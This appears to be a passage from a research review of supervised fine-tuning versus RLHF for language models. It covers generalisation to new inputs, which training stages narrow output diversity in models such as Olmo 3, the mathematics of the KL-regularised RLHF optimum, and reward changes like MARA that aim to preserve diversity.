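*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes a better-known claim about generalisation. It is only indirect evidence about RLHF, because its rewards come from a program that checks answers against a rule, with no human feedback or learned reward model.

Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then trained it further with either more SFT or PPO. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. PPO raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while more SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". PPO raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while more SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Versions of both tasks with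 images showed the same pattern.

The SFT model's accuracy of 1.3% suggests that it kept answering with compass directions whatever the new instructions were. This is a more specific failure than losing the ability to navigate, and the SFT summarisers showed nothing similar.

Later work mostly attributes SFT's poor generalisation to its data and training set-up. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning, and that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones that transfer. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap between the two methods in models that handle images.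 A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested this by matching the amount of data. Reinforcement learning on maths problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve broader reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT used about 138,000 solutions, about 98,000 of them with wrong final answers, it did about as well as reinforcement learning. It did better still when 90% of the solutions came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. That last result is weaker evidence for SFT, because SFT may simply have transferred gains made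 by reinforcement learning.

### Why might RLHF do better on unfamiliar inputs?

Kirk and colleagues mention two possible explanations but test neither. The first comes from research on imitation learning. SFT trains a model to continue text that someone else wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into situations it never encountered in training. PPO trains on the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. Unfamiliar inputs probably cause more mistakes, so this training should help most on those inputs.

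The second comes from a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg. SFT pushes a model to reproduce the example answer even when it conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, whereas RLHF reinforces only answers that the model produces. This argument seems more relevant to factual questions than to summaries, where the facts are in the input.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* describes another idea, that models trained with reinforcement learning forget less because they stay closer to the base model. This is hard to apply to Kirk et al.'s results because the KL penalty kept the RLHF models near the SFT models, not the base model.

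Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved an upper bound on how far an RLHF model falls short of the best possible model. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training prompts, so four times as many prompts halve it. The proof assumes that the true reward is available and is a linear function of fixed features. It covers new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so it does not explain success on news after training on Reddit. It also does not compare RLHF with SFT.

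A simpler explanation is that RLHF used tens of thousands of human comparisons that the SFT models never used. Best-of-16 draws on the same comparisons without PPO, and it beat RLHF at summarising news, so the comparisons may account for most of the improvement in summarisation. In instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16, so PPO probably contributed as well.

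## Why is diversity lost, and can it be kept?

RLHF narrows a model's outputs partly because its objective turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. But some models lose most of their diversity earlier, during SFT. Kirk and colleagues could not have detected a loss at that stage, because they compared RLHF models with the SFT model, not the base model.

### Which stage of training narrows the outputs?

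In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss through the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models with public checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each stage. They tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, maths and code, and measured Sentence-BERT diversity over 16 outputs per prompt. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, but the RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages.

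The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The SFT data probably explains much of the first column, since the same training method lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct SFT then started from the Think SFT model and used answers from a wider range of sources, and diversity rose from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. The Instruct line's 38-point loss is therefore a partial recovery from the 62-point loss after Think SFT.

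This is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' finding. Their SFT model was trained on summaries by many Reddit users, so it had plenty of variety for RLHF to remove. The closest equivalent in Olmo 3 is the Instruct line's DPO stage, which also trains on preferences and starts from a fairly varied model. Diversity fell during that stage from 0.223 to 0.075 on CNN/DailyMail news summaries and from 0.268 to 0.202 on Reddit posts.

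Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage is a poor comparison for RLHF. It had no KL penalty, and its rewards came from checks such as whether a maths answer is correct, which don't favour one summary of a post over another. The RL-Zero models may also have kept 93% of their diversity because training changed them little. They solved 50% to 61% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. However, one RL-Zero model trained for longer on code improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and its programs were more varied than the base model's. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly improve a model on at least one task without making its outputs less varied.

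Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their reasoning, to test whether it was limiting the variety of their answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, this doubled the final Think model's diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. That result contradicts their statement that skipping the reasoning recovered diversity "in no case". The extra variety may not be useful, because skipping the reasoning cut the quality score on news summaries by roughly half.

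Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found a similar pattern in an older model, OLMo-2-7B, with a different measure. A separate language model reads ten responses to a prompt in sequence, and diversity is low if the earlier responses make the last one easy to predict. The score is the surprise that remains, in bits per byte, multiplied by a coherence term that keeps random text from scoring well. On 150 general instructions, it averaged 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the drop. Some of that may reflect a change of format, since the base model received bare prompts and the others received them as chat messages. (The table of results gives the drop from SFT to DPO a p-value of 1.0, although the text calls it significant. An effect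 that large over 150 prompts should be significant, so the table is probably wrong.)

Earlier researchers had attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages. Karouzos and colleagues report that a 2024 workshop paper by O'Mahony and colleagues, *Attributing mode collapse in the fine-tuning of large language models*, attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Later researchers found that DPO narrowed stories and SFT narrowed reasoning. These findings could all be right for the models studied, since a stage can only remove variety that the previous stages have left.

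### What the RLHF objective asks for

The RLHF objective has an exact optimum, which shows what PPO is aiming for even if it never gets there. For one input, let p(y) be the SFT model's probability of output y, π(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward model's score. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / p(y)]

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the SFT model's probabilities, with Z as the constant that makes them add up to 1:

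π*(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/p(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J leaves

J = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. The odds between any two outputs A and B are then

π*(A) / π*(B) = [p(A) / p(B)] · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

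The table applies this to two outputs that are equally likely under the SFT model. The percentages come from the reward model's formula for predicting people's choices.

| β | A leads by one point (73% of people prefer it) | A leads by 0.2 points (55% prefer it) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 485 million to 1 |
| 0.05 | 485 million to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

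Kirk and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 for their main results. At that setting, if people would split 55 to 45 between two summaries, the ideal RLHF model writes the more popular one 55 times as often as the other. The penalty is too weak to prevent this. Even at a KL divergence of 15, roughly what their PPO runs reached, it subtracts only 0.75 points from the reward.

The formula fits two of the earlier diversity results. It concentrates probability on high-scoring summaries even when the scores are inaccurate, which may be why the smallest OPT models became repetitive with reward models no better than chance. It also applies to each input separately, so summaries of one post can become similar while summaries of different posts remain varied. LLaMA 7B kept about half of its per-input variety, so either many summaries had nearly equal scores or PPO stopped well short of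 the optimum.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to examine when the optimum gives every good output a high probability. They found that it often does not, "even with unlimited compute, high quality data, and perfect optimization". When β is small and rewards are unequal, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring outputs, as in the upper rows of the table.

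Equal rewards do not solve the problem. They are common in maths training, where every correct answer earns 1, and they make the exponential term equal to 1. If the starting model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimum keeps that ratio at any value of β, so weakening the penalty does not make the rarer solution more common relative to the other.

When two outputs differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one ends up more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the lower-scoring output starts out about 6.7 times as likely. The two end up equally likely only at a β of about 0.132. A higher β favours the output that started out more likely, and a lower β favours the higher-scoring one, so a developer would need a different β for each pair to keep both.

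"Designed to mode collapse" describes the case of unequal rewards well, but it is too strong for equal rewards, where the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between correct answers. Training can reduce diversity more than the optimum would. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random 1 or 2, with the same reward for either, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1. The formula does not account for this unless the starting model almost never wrote the other number. Small early imbalances presumably grew during training.

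*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward itself. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

### Why did a stronger penalty not help?

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on summarisation with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. They found that higher penalties led to less diversity and generally to lower win rates, although the formula implies that a higher β should keep the model closer to the SFT model and so preserve more variety.

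Kirk et al. do not explain this result. The optimum approaches the SFT model as β grows, so the models trained with a high penalty must not have reached it. PPO may have trained badly at those settings. PPO implementations usually estimate the penalty from sampled outputs, and raising β from 0.05 to 1.0 gives the noise in that estimate 20 times the weight. A learning rate that suited 0.05 may also have been wrong for 1.0. Either problem could lower both quality and diversity, but this is speculation. The sweep does show that developers cannot rely on raising β alone to restore diversity.

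### Was the lost variety worth having?

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only variety among acceptable outputs, because variety among bad answers is of little use. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each specifying an input format but not what the program should do, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as different if they gave different results on any test input.

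Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, of which 9 are distinct, while a preference-trained model writes 28, of which 16 are distinct. The second model repeats itself more, but it is more useful to someone who wants many working programs.

Shypula and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning produced more distinct valid programs than SFT models, by 2.5 standard deviations. But they were less diverse, by 2.3 standard deviations, on an embedding measure that ignores validity. Among valid programs, preference-trained models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. Some of the reinforcement learning models had also been trained with DPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of PPO.

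The results for creative writing were similar, but they depend more on how the score combines quality and variety. An AI judge rated each story's quality from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair of stories was the product of their two quality ratings and their dissimilarity. If both ratings rise from 0.5 to 0.9, their product more than triples, so the score goes up even if the stories become half as different. A novelist looking for unusual ideas might prefer the more varied stories despite their lower quality.

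Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects in Olmo 3 by measuring diversity among all outputs and then among correct outputs only. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements, 83.4% of the drop in diversity remained after they removed the incorrect outputs. On maths problems, 57% to 64% remained. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, only 38% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among wrong answers. They report less than 10% for HumanEval, but the base model solved so few of those problems that there were hardly any correct programs to compare.

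Variety among correct answers is useful when a system samples several answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the final Think model's by only 0.4, largely because that model was already right 93% of the time. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both had about 49% accuracy on them. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting while the Think model gained 7.

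For stories, the trade-off is harder to judge. The final Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but Sentence-BERT diversity fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity and won only about half of their comparisons.

### Can training keep more of it?

Broader SFT data helps preserve diversity at first. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who care about variety to use example answers from several models instead of one or two. But the Instruct line lost its advantage in the later stages and finished with slightly less diversity than the Think line. Broader SFT data may therefore not be enough if the later stages stay the same.

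Other researchers change the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each output's reward by the model's current probability of producing it, so that a rare good answer gets a larger boost than a common one. If each update treats that probability as a fixed number, the model learns to produce outputs in proportion to their rewards, so two equally good answers become equally likely. Developers can then use the KL penalty only to keep the model near its starting point.

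GX-Chen and colleagues' method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), works from the formula for the optimum. It picks a threshold for a good output and an anchor z, the good output that the starting model finds most likely. Every good output y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · [log p(z) − log p(y)].

Putting this into the formula for π* cancels p(y) and leaves p(z) · e^(r(z)/β) / Z, which is the same for every good output. The ideal model therefore produces all of them equally often. Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards.

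In the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot conversations with a learned reward model, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a related method that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. They tested two versions of MARA, one with the usual KL penalty and one with forward KL, which swaps the two models in the divergence formula.

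| Training | Score from a separate reward model | EAD | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The forward KL version had the highest quality score and produced the most distinct kinds of answer. The gain from the usual version is less certain, because it led RLOO in distinct answers by only 0.26, about the standard error of each figure. Neither version improved embedding diversity, the closest equivalent to the Sentence-BERT score that fell sharply in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. All four trained models scored lower on this measure than the starting model.

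GX-Chen and colleagues also used MARA to train a model that proposes drug molecules. In one of the two tasks, the average number of different high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 with the same number of reward calculations. The number of structurally distinct groups among them fell from 67 to 59, with a wide margin of error, so the additional molecules were probably variations on structures the model had already found.
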